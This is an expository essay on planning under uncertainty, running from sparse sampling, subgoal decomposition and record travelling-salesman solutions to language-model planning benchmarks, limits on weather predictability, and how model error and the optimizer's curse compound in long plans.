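When actions have uncertain outcomes, a planner's search tree branches at every outcome as well as every choice. If snow may close any of thirty roads each week, there are 2^30 possible combinations of open and closed roads. With ten actions to choose from each week, a three-week look-ahead has about 10^30 branches. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proved that a planner can ignore nearly all of these branches and still act almost as well as possible.

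Sparse sampling needs a simulator that takes a situation and an action and returns a randomly drawn next situation with its reward. From the current situation, the planner tries each of its k actions C times in the simulator. It repeats this from each resulting situation until it has looked H steps ahead. Then it works backwards, averaging over the C samples for each action and keeping the best action at each point. It takes the action that comes out best, observes what actually happens and plans again from the new situation.

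The planner simulates on the order of (kC)^H branches, where k is the number of available actions, C is the number of samples per action, and H is the number of steps it looks ahead. This total does not depend on the number of possible situations. Opinion polls work for a similar reason, since the sample needed for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the population. A few dozen simulated weeks cover very few of the possible combinations of closed roads, but they give a fair estimate of how much medicine arrives on average, which is all the planner needs. With 10 actions and 20 samples per action, the agency's three-week look-ahead takes 200^3, or 8 million, branches.

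The number of branches still grows exponentially with the horizon H. Looking ten weeks ahead with the same 20 samples takes 200^10, or about 10^23, branches, and Kearns and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth with the horizon without further assumptions about the problem. The guarantee also requires far more than 20 samples. Suppose there are ten actions, rewards are at most 1 a step, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. To guarantee a result within a tenth of the largest possible value, their formulas require 79 steps and about 6 × 10^10 samples per action, or roughly 10^930 branches in all. Anyone who uses the method in practice must therefore use far fewer steps and samples and give up the guarantee. Small samples also miss rare events. If a disaster happens once in a thousand times, a hundred samples have a 90% chance of missing it, which matters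 if the disaster is bad enough to dominate the average.

### Dividing a problem into subgoals

A 12-step problem with ten options at each step has 10^12 candidate plans. If a planner can divide it into three independent parts of four steps, each part has 10^4 candidates, for a total of 30,000, or about 33 million times fewer. A 120-step problem divided into 30 such parts has 300,000 candidates instead of 10^120, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the problem.

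*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* formalizes this argument. A hierarchical planner first solves a simplified problem, then uses the steps of that solution as subgoals and fills in the detail between them. The paper shows that this can reduce an exponential search to a linear one under assumptions that it identifies but describes as difficult to guarantee in general.

The main difficulty is that the parts of a plan usually affect one another. The best way to make the second delivery depends on where the lorry is after the first and how much fuel it has left. Suppose each part of the 12-step problem can end in m situations that affect the later parts. The planner then has to solve the second and third parts from m starting points each, which gives 10^4 × (1 + 2m) candidates in total.

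| Situations that matter after each part | Candidates to examine |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent parts) | 30,000 |
| 10 | 210,000 |
| 1,000 | about 20 million |
| A different one for every sequence of actions | about 10^12 |

In the last row, the third part alone has 10^8 starting points with 10^4 continuations each, so dividing the problem saves no work. A good division leaves little to carry over from one part to the next. An agency with a separate lorry and fuel store for each town could divide its problem this way, but an agency with a single lorry has to keep track of where the lorry is and what it holds.

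Subgoals can also conflict directly. Korf (1985) gave the example of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where the goal divides into subgoals, such as putting each small cube in its place, but every known method of solving the puzzle has to undo some of them along the way. A planner that never disturbed finished pieces would get stuck. Korf proposed searching in advance for *macro-operators*, sequences of moves that put one more piece in place and restore the finished ones by the end. The planner can then treat each sequence as a single action and achieve the subgoals in order. Once found, the sequences work for every scrambled cube.

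Many of the problems that researchers use to test planners divide easily. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines the *width* of a problem as, roughly, how many conditions a planner must track together to reach the goal. The search discards any situation that doesn't contain a new combination of conditions. For width 1, it keeps a situation only if some single condition is true for the first time, so with 100 conditions it keeps about 100 situations out of a possible 2^100. For width 2, it looks for new pairs, of which there are 4,950. The search time grows exponentially with the width, but Lipovetzky and Geffner found that many standard test domains have a small width if the goal is a single condition. Goals with several conditions are harder, so they use the same search to achieve those conditions one after another.

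Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, remark that there was no good explanation for why so many domains have small width, and set out to provide one. Part of the reason may be that the test problems were written by people, who tend to write problems they can see how to solve. If so, the small width of these problems is weaker evidence that problems nobody designed also have small width.

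### Near-optimal answers and the travelling salesman

The relief agency would accept a tour 1% longer than the shortest, so its planner can use methods that start from any reasonable tour and keep improving it, for example by removing a few roads and reconnecting the pieces by a shorter route. These methods find good tours quickly, but they don't show how much longer a tour is than the shortest one. That takes a separate calculation of a *lower bound*, a length that no tour can be shorter than.

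The travelling salesman problem is the best-documented case, because a group centred on the University of Waterloo has published its results for decades. The group's LKH program finds very good tours, and its Concorde program computes lower bounds on the length of the shortest tour. Concorde starts by allowing impossible tours, in which the salesman can split in half at a fork and take both roads. The shortest of these is easy to find. Concorde then adds rules that every real tour satisfies but the current impossible one breaks, which raises the bound. If the bound reaches the length of the best known tour, that tour is the shortest. Otherwise, Concorde uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and prunes those that can't contain a shorter tour.

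The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a walk of just over 178 days. By the estimated walking times, no other order of visits would save even one second. It is the largest tour on a road map that anyone has proved to be the shortest. The computation ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and could not have checked every possible tour, since their number is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The page also quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between just 22 cities, which is about right for a computer that checks all 2.6 × 10^19 tours at a billion a second.

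For many years the largest travelling salesman problem solved exactly was a set of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* reports that Concorde solved it in 2005–06, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. The university's *hyg109399* has since reported the shortest route through 109,399 stars, measured in straight-line distances. The team says this has a claim to be the largest exact solution, but notes that it also solved the full catalogue of 119,614 stars, which it declined to count as a separate example, and that an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs was much harder despite having fewer than half as many stops.

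| Instance | Places | Best tour |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | Shortest possible |
| Chip-design points | 85,900 | Shortest possible |
| Stars from the HYG catalogue | 109,399 | Shortest possible |
| Populated places of the world | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0471% too long |
| Stars within a larger catalogue | 2,079,471 | At most 0.00074% too long |
| Stars mapped by the Gaia spacecraft | 1,331,906,450 | At most 0.38% too long |

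There may be little left to gain on the world tour. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata found the current best tour in October 2025. It is 7,515,756 kilometres long, which is 44 metres shorter than the previous record from 2021 and about 3,538 kilometres longer than the lower bound from 2007. Nobody knows how much of that difference arises because the tour is too long and how much because the bound is too low. For the 1.33 billion Gaia stars, the University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* attributes most of the gap between its tour and lower bound to the bound.

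Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Solving the tour of 109,399 stars took 128 days of processor time. The pub tour took 250 years, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, and the program had to divide the problem into 557,271 cases. That is far fewer than the number of possible pub tours, which has over 211,000 digits. The University of Waterloo's *FNC19402* lists an instance with only 19,402 points as unsolved, with a best known tour of 59,287 units and a lower bound of 59,275.

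Cook argues in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that people wrongly take the hardness theorems to rule out exact answers to realistic examples. The records support him, but they are limited evidence about planning in general, because every distance is known and fixed, nobody chooses the cities to defeat the program, and distances on a map obey rules that make short tours easier to find. If the distances could be any numbers, no fast method could guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P = NP.

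### Language models on formal planning tasks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, plan by writing out their reasoning and then a plan, without a purpose-built search program. Until recently they did this badly. Studies from 2023 onwards found that they failed even simple planning tasks, and some researchers concluded that they cannot plan. Goebel and Zips tested nine models, all released by early 2025, on 93 problems. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, solved 63.4%, while the search program Fast Downward solved all but two.

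Newer models have overturned that conclusion. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, which reduced the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, whereas an earlier standard test stopped at five. Each model received the formal description of a task, examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had one attempt and no tools. A task counted as solved only if a separate program, VAL, found the whole plan valid. Three classical planners tried the same tasks with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

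Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. LAMA, the usual baseline in earlier studies, solved 204. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, its older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string that gave no hint of its meaning. Classical planners ignore names, so their results don't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 231 and GPT-5 to 152.

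| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names hidden | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
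| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks out of 360 depends on the choice of domains. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four and lost in the other four. In Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, it solved 36 more tasks, which exceeds its overall lead. Spanner also exposes a weakness of classical estimates that assume nothing is ever used up. Each spanner works only once and the agent cannot go back for more, but these estimates treat one spanner as enough. That may be why LAMA solved only 15 of the Spanner tasks. Chance also plays some part, since each model had a single attempt, and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with the names hidden than with them shown.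 The overall result is therefore better read as a draw.

Even with the names hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure in its written reasoning, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never recognised the other four domains, and its total on those fell only from 141 to 134 when the names were hidden. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability does not come only from recalling familiar domains.

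The models can produce long plans that are correct. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for the lift problem. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the required stacks from there. This is the same shortcut that makes the problem easy in theory, and it needs little search but gives a longer plan than necessary. Long valid plans therefore do not show that the models search better than a classical planner.

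The tests accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. The language models also cannot guarantee that they will find a plan whenever one exists or that their plans are valid, so the checker was essential. The classical planners typically finished within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run.

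A language model can also write a planner instead of a plan. In *GenePlan* (2026), language models write and repeatedly revise programs meant to solve any task in a given domain. The score for each task is the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of the program's plan, or zero if the program fails. The programs averaged 0.91 across eight domains, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit, even though the models that wrote them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were already old. The models were much worse at writing working programs when the task descriptions used meaningless names.

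Results for newer models come mainly from less formal tests. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) requires a model to find the right software tools in a very large collection and use them in the right order, discovering what is available as it goes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 52%. GPT-5.4 also completed 52%, but its small version completed only 3%. These percentages are not comparable with the competition results, because in the competition the model was given the full list of actions and their effects at the start.

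## Why forecasts of physical systems lose accuracy

In planning competitions, every action has exactly the effects that its description lists, so a planner can work out the result of a thousand steps as surely as the result of one. A planner in the physical world starts from measurements, which are always slightly wrong. In some systems these errors hardly matter, but in others a tiny error at the start soon spoils the forecast, and even much better measurements extend it only a little.

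### How small errors grow

A clock that gains a second a day is a minute fast after 60 days, and a clock ten times as accurate is a minute fast after 600. A clock's error grows by the same *amount* each day, so ten times the accuracy keeps it useful for ten times as long.

In a *chaotic* system the error grows by the same *factor* each day. Two copies of the system that start almost alike drift apart, and the further apart they are, the faster they separate. This is *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. If the error grows at a rate λ times its present size, then

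error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt).

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and the error doubles every ln 2 / λ units of time. Strictly, λ is a long-run average, because errors grow faster in some situations than in others.

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, such as the error of simply guessing the long-run average. Setting error(T) equal to the tolerance and taking logarithms gives the *forecast horizon*:

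T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / error(0)).

Dividing the initial error by ten extends the forecast horizon by ln 10 / λ, or about 2.3/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error. If errors double every day, each tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 days. The fifth such gain adds the same 3.3 days as the first, though it may be far harder to achieve. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, the same kind that exhaustive search gets from more computation.

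The formula holds only while the error is small. The error stops growing once the forecast differs from reality as much as two randomly chosen states of the system differ from each other. By then a planner would do better to use the average than a detailed forecast. If daily temperatures vary around their average with variance σ², always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of σ². A detailed forecast that is uncorrelated with the real weather gives 2σ², because its own variation adds to the weather's.

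### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The pinball calculation published by AI Impacts shows where such growth comes from. Heninger (2023) imagines three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, at the corners of a triangle, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

If the ball's path would pass a distance b from the centre of a disk, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small sideways error e in the path changes θ by e/(R cos θ), which is at least e/R. The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2e/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least

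2L/R × e = (2 × 5 / 2) × e = 5e.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. After 12 bounces, an error of 10^-10 metres, about the size of an atom, grows to at least 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm. This exceeds the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
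|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres, a thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| 10^-10 metres, about one atom | 11.9 |
| 10^-17 metres | 21.9 |

A thousandfold better measurement adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about four bounces.

Heninger's board is flat and frictionless, with perfectly circular disks and no powered bumpers, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces. The player knows the launch velocity exactly. The calculation also ignores the errors in direction that build up from one bounce to the next, which would shorten the prediction horizon. However, slope and friction can erase differences between paths. For example, a ball on a sloping board ends up at the bottom whichever path it takes. Heninger's conclusion that a real table must be even harder to predict therefore doesn't hold for every omitted detail.

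Heninger also claims that nobody could ever place the ball more accurately than the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows far smaller errors. If an 80-gram ball takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, its position could be accurate to about 10^-17 metres before the resulting error in velocity mattered as much. The atomic limit is an engineering one, because the surfaces of the ball and disks are made of vibrating atoms. Heninger's main point still holds, because making the limit ten million times smaller adds only ten predictable bounces.

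### Flows with many scales

In ordinary chaos, if measurement error is the only thing limiting a forecast, a planner can extend the forecast as far as they like by measuring more precisely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some flows have a fixed limit beyond which more precise measurement cannot extend a forecast.

The atmosphere contains eddies ranging from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres wide, and small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes the forecast of them useless, then spreads to eddies twice their size, and then to still larger ones. Measuring smaller eddies extends the forecast, but each halving of the smallest size measured adds less time than the one before.

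Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors take five days to spread from eddies half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. In ordinary turbulence, each stage further down takes about 0.63 times as long as the one above it. The total is

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

An observer who measured eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size could forecast about 13.4 days ahead. Measuring every smaller eddy perfectly would add only about three hours.

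The sum is finite only if small eddies contain enough energy. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues recount in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Lorenz found that the forecast horizon is finite if energy falls off with wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) more slowly than k^-3. Ordinary turbulence, at k^(-5/3), meets this condition. At exactly k^-3, every stage takes equally long, so the sum has no limit. In the atmosphere, the rate depends on scale. Sun and Zhang, in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (2020), take k^-3 as the observed pattern for large weather systems, while the energy in smaller ones falls off more slowly.

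Lorenz's model was also very simple. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites recent work arguing that the model cannot be used to quantify the real limit because it omits friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. Lorenz later acknowledged this.

In detailed weather models, errors spread from small scales to large ones. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages. Tiny errors first grow in storm clouds, until after 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones. Waves in the air then carry the errors outwards. Finally, the errors grow into larger and larger weather patterns, reaching the largest after about two weeks. This spread limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however small the initial error. Selz and Craig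 use "butterfly effect" only for this spread, although the term popularly means any sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

### The two-week limit for weather

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Errors in the report's early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

Zhang and colleagues made a modern estimate for weather forecasts in the middle latitudes. Forecasters usually judge forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern about five kilometres up by how well the predicted departures from normal correlate with the real ones. They count a forecast as useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. By this measure, the best forecasts were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier.

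To see how much further ahead weather could be forecast, Zhang and colleagues used the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, they ran ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as present measurement errors, then ten more with differences a tenth as large. All these runs used the same model, so only the differences in their starting states could make them diverge. As a check, they also ran a single pair of forecasts with an American 3-kilometre model.

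The tenfold improvement extended useful forecasts by up to five days, and by much less for small features such as thunderstorms. At 15 days, even the runs that had started almost identically looked like random samples of the weather for that time of year. For example, northern Europe had a severe cold spell in January 2016, but one of these runs predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold over the United States.

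The experiment alone does not show that forecasts can never reach further ahead. If errors simply grew exponentially, gaining five days from a tenfold reduction in initial error would mean that errors double every 1.5 days, and a second tenfold reduction would add another five days. Zhang and colleagues treat the smaller errors as nearly perfect measurement, which assumes that the second reduction would add much less. Runs with even smaller errors support that assumption. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over once initial errors fall to about a tenth of today's. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows diminishing returns of this kind in two physics-based models.

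These experiments measure how predictable a model's atmosphere is, and the real one may be more or less predictable. Žagar and Szunyogh objected to the method. Sun and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) that concerns about model error don't apply to an intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. That settles what the limit means, but estimates of its length in days still come from imperfect models.

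### Machine-learned models and hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on records of past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day and compared it with the weather that followed. They then computed how to change each of the millions of starting values to reduce the error, and adjusted them all slightly. They repeated this process, gradually extending the period they were trying to match.

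They adjusted the starting states for 732 starting times in 2020 to match 14 days of weather, and for 61 of those times, using more precise arithmetic, to match 32 days. The adjustments cut the error ten days ahead by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In the 32-day set, forecasts stayed useful by the usual 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

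| Forecast or experiment | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Best actual forecasts of large-scale midlatitude weather, around 2018 | About 10 days |
| The same, if initial errors were ten times smaller | Up to 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of storm-resolving models, midlatitudes | 17 days |
| Nearly identical runs of storm-resolving models, tropics | Over 20 days |
| Averages over many runs | About 23 days |
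| GraphCast with starting states fitted to the known outcome | 27.5 days |

The last row is not a forecast, because finding these starting states requires knowing the weather that follows. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such states exist, and argue from this that the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long. In their favour, the adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in the weather record.

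The adjustments may instead have made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. Errors in GraphCast double in about a day, so a small change to the starting state can grow roughly a thousandfold in ten days. A fitting procedure can therefore use small changes to push the forecast a long way towards a known answer, whether or not the new starting state is closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of that difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information.

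Machine-learned models are also a doubtful test of the butterfly effect because they don't seem to reproduce it. Selz and Craig ran six of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement errors. In a physics-based model with a grid as fine as 2.5 kilometres, these differences grew quickly in storm clouds and spread. No machine-learned model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise, which in some cases depended on whether the model ran on a graphics processor or an ordinary one. The experiment used a single starting date, though the runs covered the whole globe and many kinds of weather.

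Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to training data that leaves out small and fast motions. They tested this on equations that couple eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks of identical design, trained on everything at short intervals, did show rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather comes in separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Going from the 24-hour version to the 1-hour version, small errors grew more as they do in physics-based models, while useful forecasts shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. (The 1-hour version also has to take 24 times as many steps, which may account for some of the loss.)

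They attribute this to the models learning the average effect of small motions on large ones without the errors that small motions introduce. The models therefore forecast well but may underestimate how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that physics-based models are always right when the two kinds of model disagree.

Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes their earlier 30-day interpretation less certain. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. About two weeks remains the best-supported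 estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, though nobody has proved it.

### What remains predictable

A planner can still forecast a good deal beyond the horizon, but not what will happen at a particular place and time.

Averages are the most familiar example. If snow closes the pass on three winter days in ten, a 90-day winter should have about 27 closures. If each day were independent of the others, the total would fall between about 18 and 36 in 19 winters out of 20. Snow usually lasts longer than a day, and if closures came in spells of about three days, the range would widen to roughly 12 to 42. Even the wider range is enough to decide how much medicine to store in the far towns before winter.

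Conserved quantities limit what can happen. Nobody can predict where Heninger's pinball will be after twenty bounces, but on his frictionless board it will still be moving at its launch speed. Nobody can follow a parcel of water through rapids, but all the water that enters a reservoir must stay there, flow out, seep away or evaporate. An engineer can plan the water supply from those totals.

Slow processes also make some prediction possible past the horizon. Winter follows autumn regardless of this week's weather, and a warm ocean changes the odds for months. Forecasts for the third and fourth weeks therefore give probabilities, such as the chance of an unusually warm week, and contests score them against long-run frequencies. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents ECMWF's first machine-learned model for this range, reports slightly better scores than ECMWF's physics-based system in such a contest.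 Because observations cover only a few decades, *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one weather model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second model on it to predict the distant date in a single step. The second model's skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's existing long-range system.

In a stable system λ is negative, so errors shrink. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and a thermostat brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points. Engineers build systems this way partly so that nobody has to know their exact initial state. Professional pinball players, Heninger notes, exploit the same property. They catch the ball with a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the disks where its path is chaotic. (Steering a chaotic system with repeated small corrections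 is another possibility, which belongs with feedback.)

Forecasts of a system's long-run averages can also fail. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Records from one period or pattern are then a poor guide to another. A model that forecasts details well may still get the long run wrong. GraphCast, for example, becomes unstable in forecasts beyond about 45 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that machine-learned models also do poorly at forecasting weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

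A planner needs only the forecasts that could change a decision. The dispatcher choosing between the pass and the valley road would have given the same order whether the estimated chance of an open pass was 60% or 80%. Two months ahead, the agency has to decide how much to store and how many drivers to hire, and it needs only the likely number of closures to do so. It can wait to choose the road until the day before, when a detailed forecast is accurate.

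This doesn't work when the agency must commit early to something that depends on one day's weather. If it has to book an aircraft two months ahead and can't change the date later, it can choose the date that has most often been clear in past years, but however much analysis it does when it books, it can't predict whether that day will be clear.

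## How errors in the model and in execution add up

A ten-week delivery plan depends on a chain of forecasts, unlike an aircraft booking made two months ahead, which depends on only one. The agency bases each week's forecast on the previous one, so a mistake in its model of the world can make the forecasts wrong for every later week as well as the week in which it occurs.

### Errors in the model

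Suppose each step of a plan can earn at most 1, and at each step the model has a chance ε of predicting the wrong outcome. Assume the worst, that once prediction and reality part ways they never come together again. The chance that they have parted by step t is at most εt, so on average the model may misjudge the value of that step by up to εt. Over T steps, the total is at most

ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

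A planner can both overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one, so its pick can fall short of the best plan by up to twice this amount, εT(T + 1), or roughly εT².

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, a 10-step plan can lose at most 0.11 out of a possible 10, and a 100-step plan at most 10.1 out of 100. Making the plan ten times as long therefore makes the possible loss 92 times as large. If the model is wrong once in a hundred steps, the 10-step plan can lose at most 1.1. For the 100-step plan, the formula gives a maximum loss of 101 out of a possible 100, so it doesn't rule out losing everything.

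Actual losses are often much smaller, because many errors don't last. A lorry that runs a day late may catch up over the weekend. If each wrong prediction affects at most three steps, the loss is at most 6εT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Replanning from fresh observations also stops errors from lasting, as they otherwise would in a chaotic system.

Engineers usually train models learned from data to predict the next situation from a real one, but during planning the model starts each step after the first from its own last prediction. A slightly wrong prediction can lead it into situations that never appear in its training data, where its errors are larger. A model that is very accurate one step ahead may therefore still produce bad plans.

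### Planning less far ahead

If errors build up with distance, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that when an agent estimates its model from limited data, planning with a short horizon can earn more in the real world than planning with the true one, even when both are judged by long-term total reward. An agent can shorten its horizon by discounting later rewards more heavily when it plans. A discount of 10% per step gives a horizon of roughly ten steps, and a discount of 50% gives roughly two.

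To see the trade-off, suppose that a planner loses 5 by looking only one step ahead, and that each further step halves this loss. Suppose also that errors in its model cost it εH² when it looks H steps ahead. With ε = 0.01, the total loss is smallest at six steps, where it is about 0.5. At 20 steps it is 4, almost as bad as looking one step ahead. With a model ten times as accurate, the best horizon is nine steps. (The numbers are invented, but any loss of this general shape has a best horizon that lengthens as the model improves.)

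Jiang and colleagues explain the result as a form of overfitting, which means fitting a statistical model to chance patterns in a small sample. An agent that looks one step ahead compares only immediate rewards, so if it knows those, errors in its estimates of where each action leads don't affect its choice. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be optimal under some set of estimated probabilities, so chance patterns in the data can lead the agent to a wider range of policies.

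If the model is exact, there is nothing to overfit, and a shorter horizon can only make the policy worse. An agent can also use different horizons for different decisions. The relief agency might use long records of prices to plan fuel purchases a year ahead, but plan trips over the pass only three days ahead.

### The optimizer's curse

Overfitting can mislead an agent even if it looks only one step ahead. Estimates of a plan's value contain random error, and a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. The chosen plan's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate taken alone is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

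In the simplest case, all the plans are equally good, and each estimate is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The plan with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 1.5σ on average if there are 10 plans, 3.2σ if there are 1,000, and 4.9σ if there are a million. Searching more plans therefore increases the overestimate without finding a better plan.

When plans differ in quality, a wider search finds better ones, but the disappointment also grows. The last two columns below assume that the plans' true values have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ, as the noise.

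| Plans compared | Overrating if all plans are equally good | Estimate of the best-looking plan if plans vary | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.2σ | 1.1σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 4.6σ | 2.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 6.9σ | 3.4σ |

The effect is smaller when the plans differ greatly in true value, because the plan that looks best is then usually the best one. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations if they are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation had a fault and gave only 0.22 for the middle case.

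The curse does harm when some estimates are noisier than others. If the planner would have chosen the same plan anyway, the disappointment alone does no harm. Suppose the agency has a familiar plan it knows is worth 2, and many bold plans that are really worth 0, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. If it considers ten bold plans, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will look better than the familiar plan. If it considers a thousand, at least one almost certainly will, and the wider search will lead the agency to give up a plan worth 2 for one worth nothing.

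The curse can also occur many times within a single search. In sparse sampling, it can occur at every point in the tree, and the overestimated values pass back from each step to the one before.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. Before comparing plans, the planner should pull each estimate towards what it expected of such plans beforehand, and pull harder the noisier the estimate is. If true values are normally distributed around an average μ with standard deviation τ, the corrected value is

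μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − μ).

Suppose μ = 0 and τ = 1. A plan with an estimate of 3 and a noise level of 2 has a corrected value of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. A plan with an estimate of 1.5 and a noise level of 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, so the planner should prefer it. If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction does not change the ranking and only lowers expectations.

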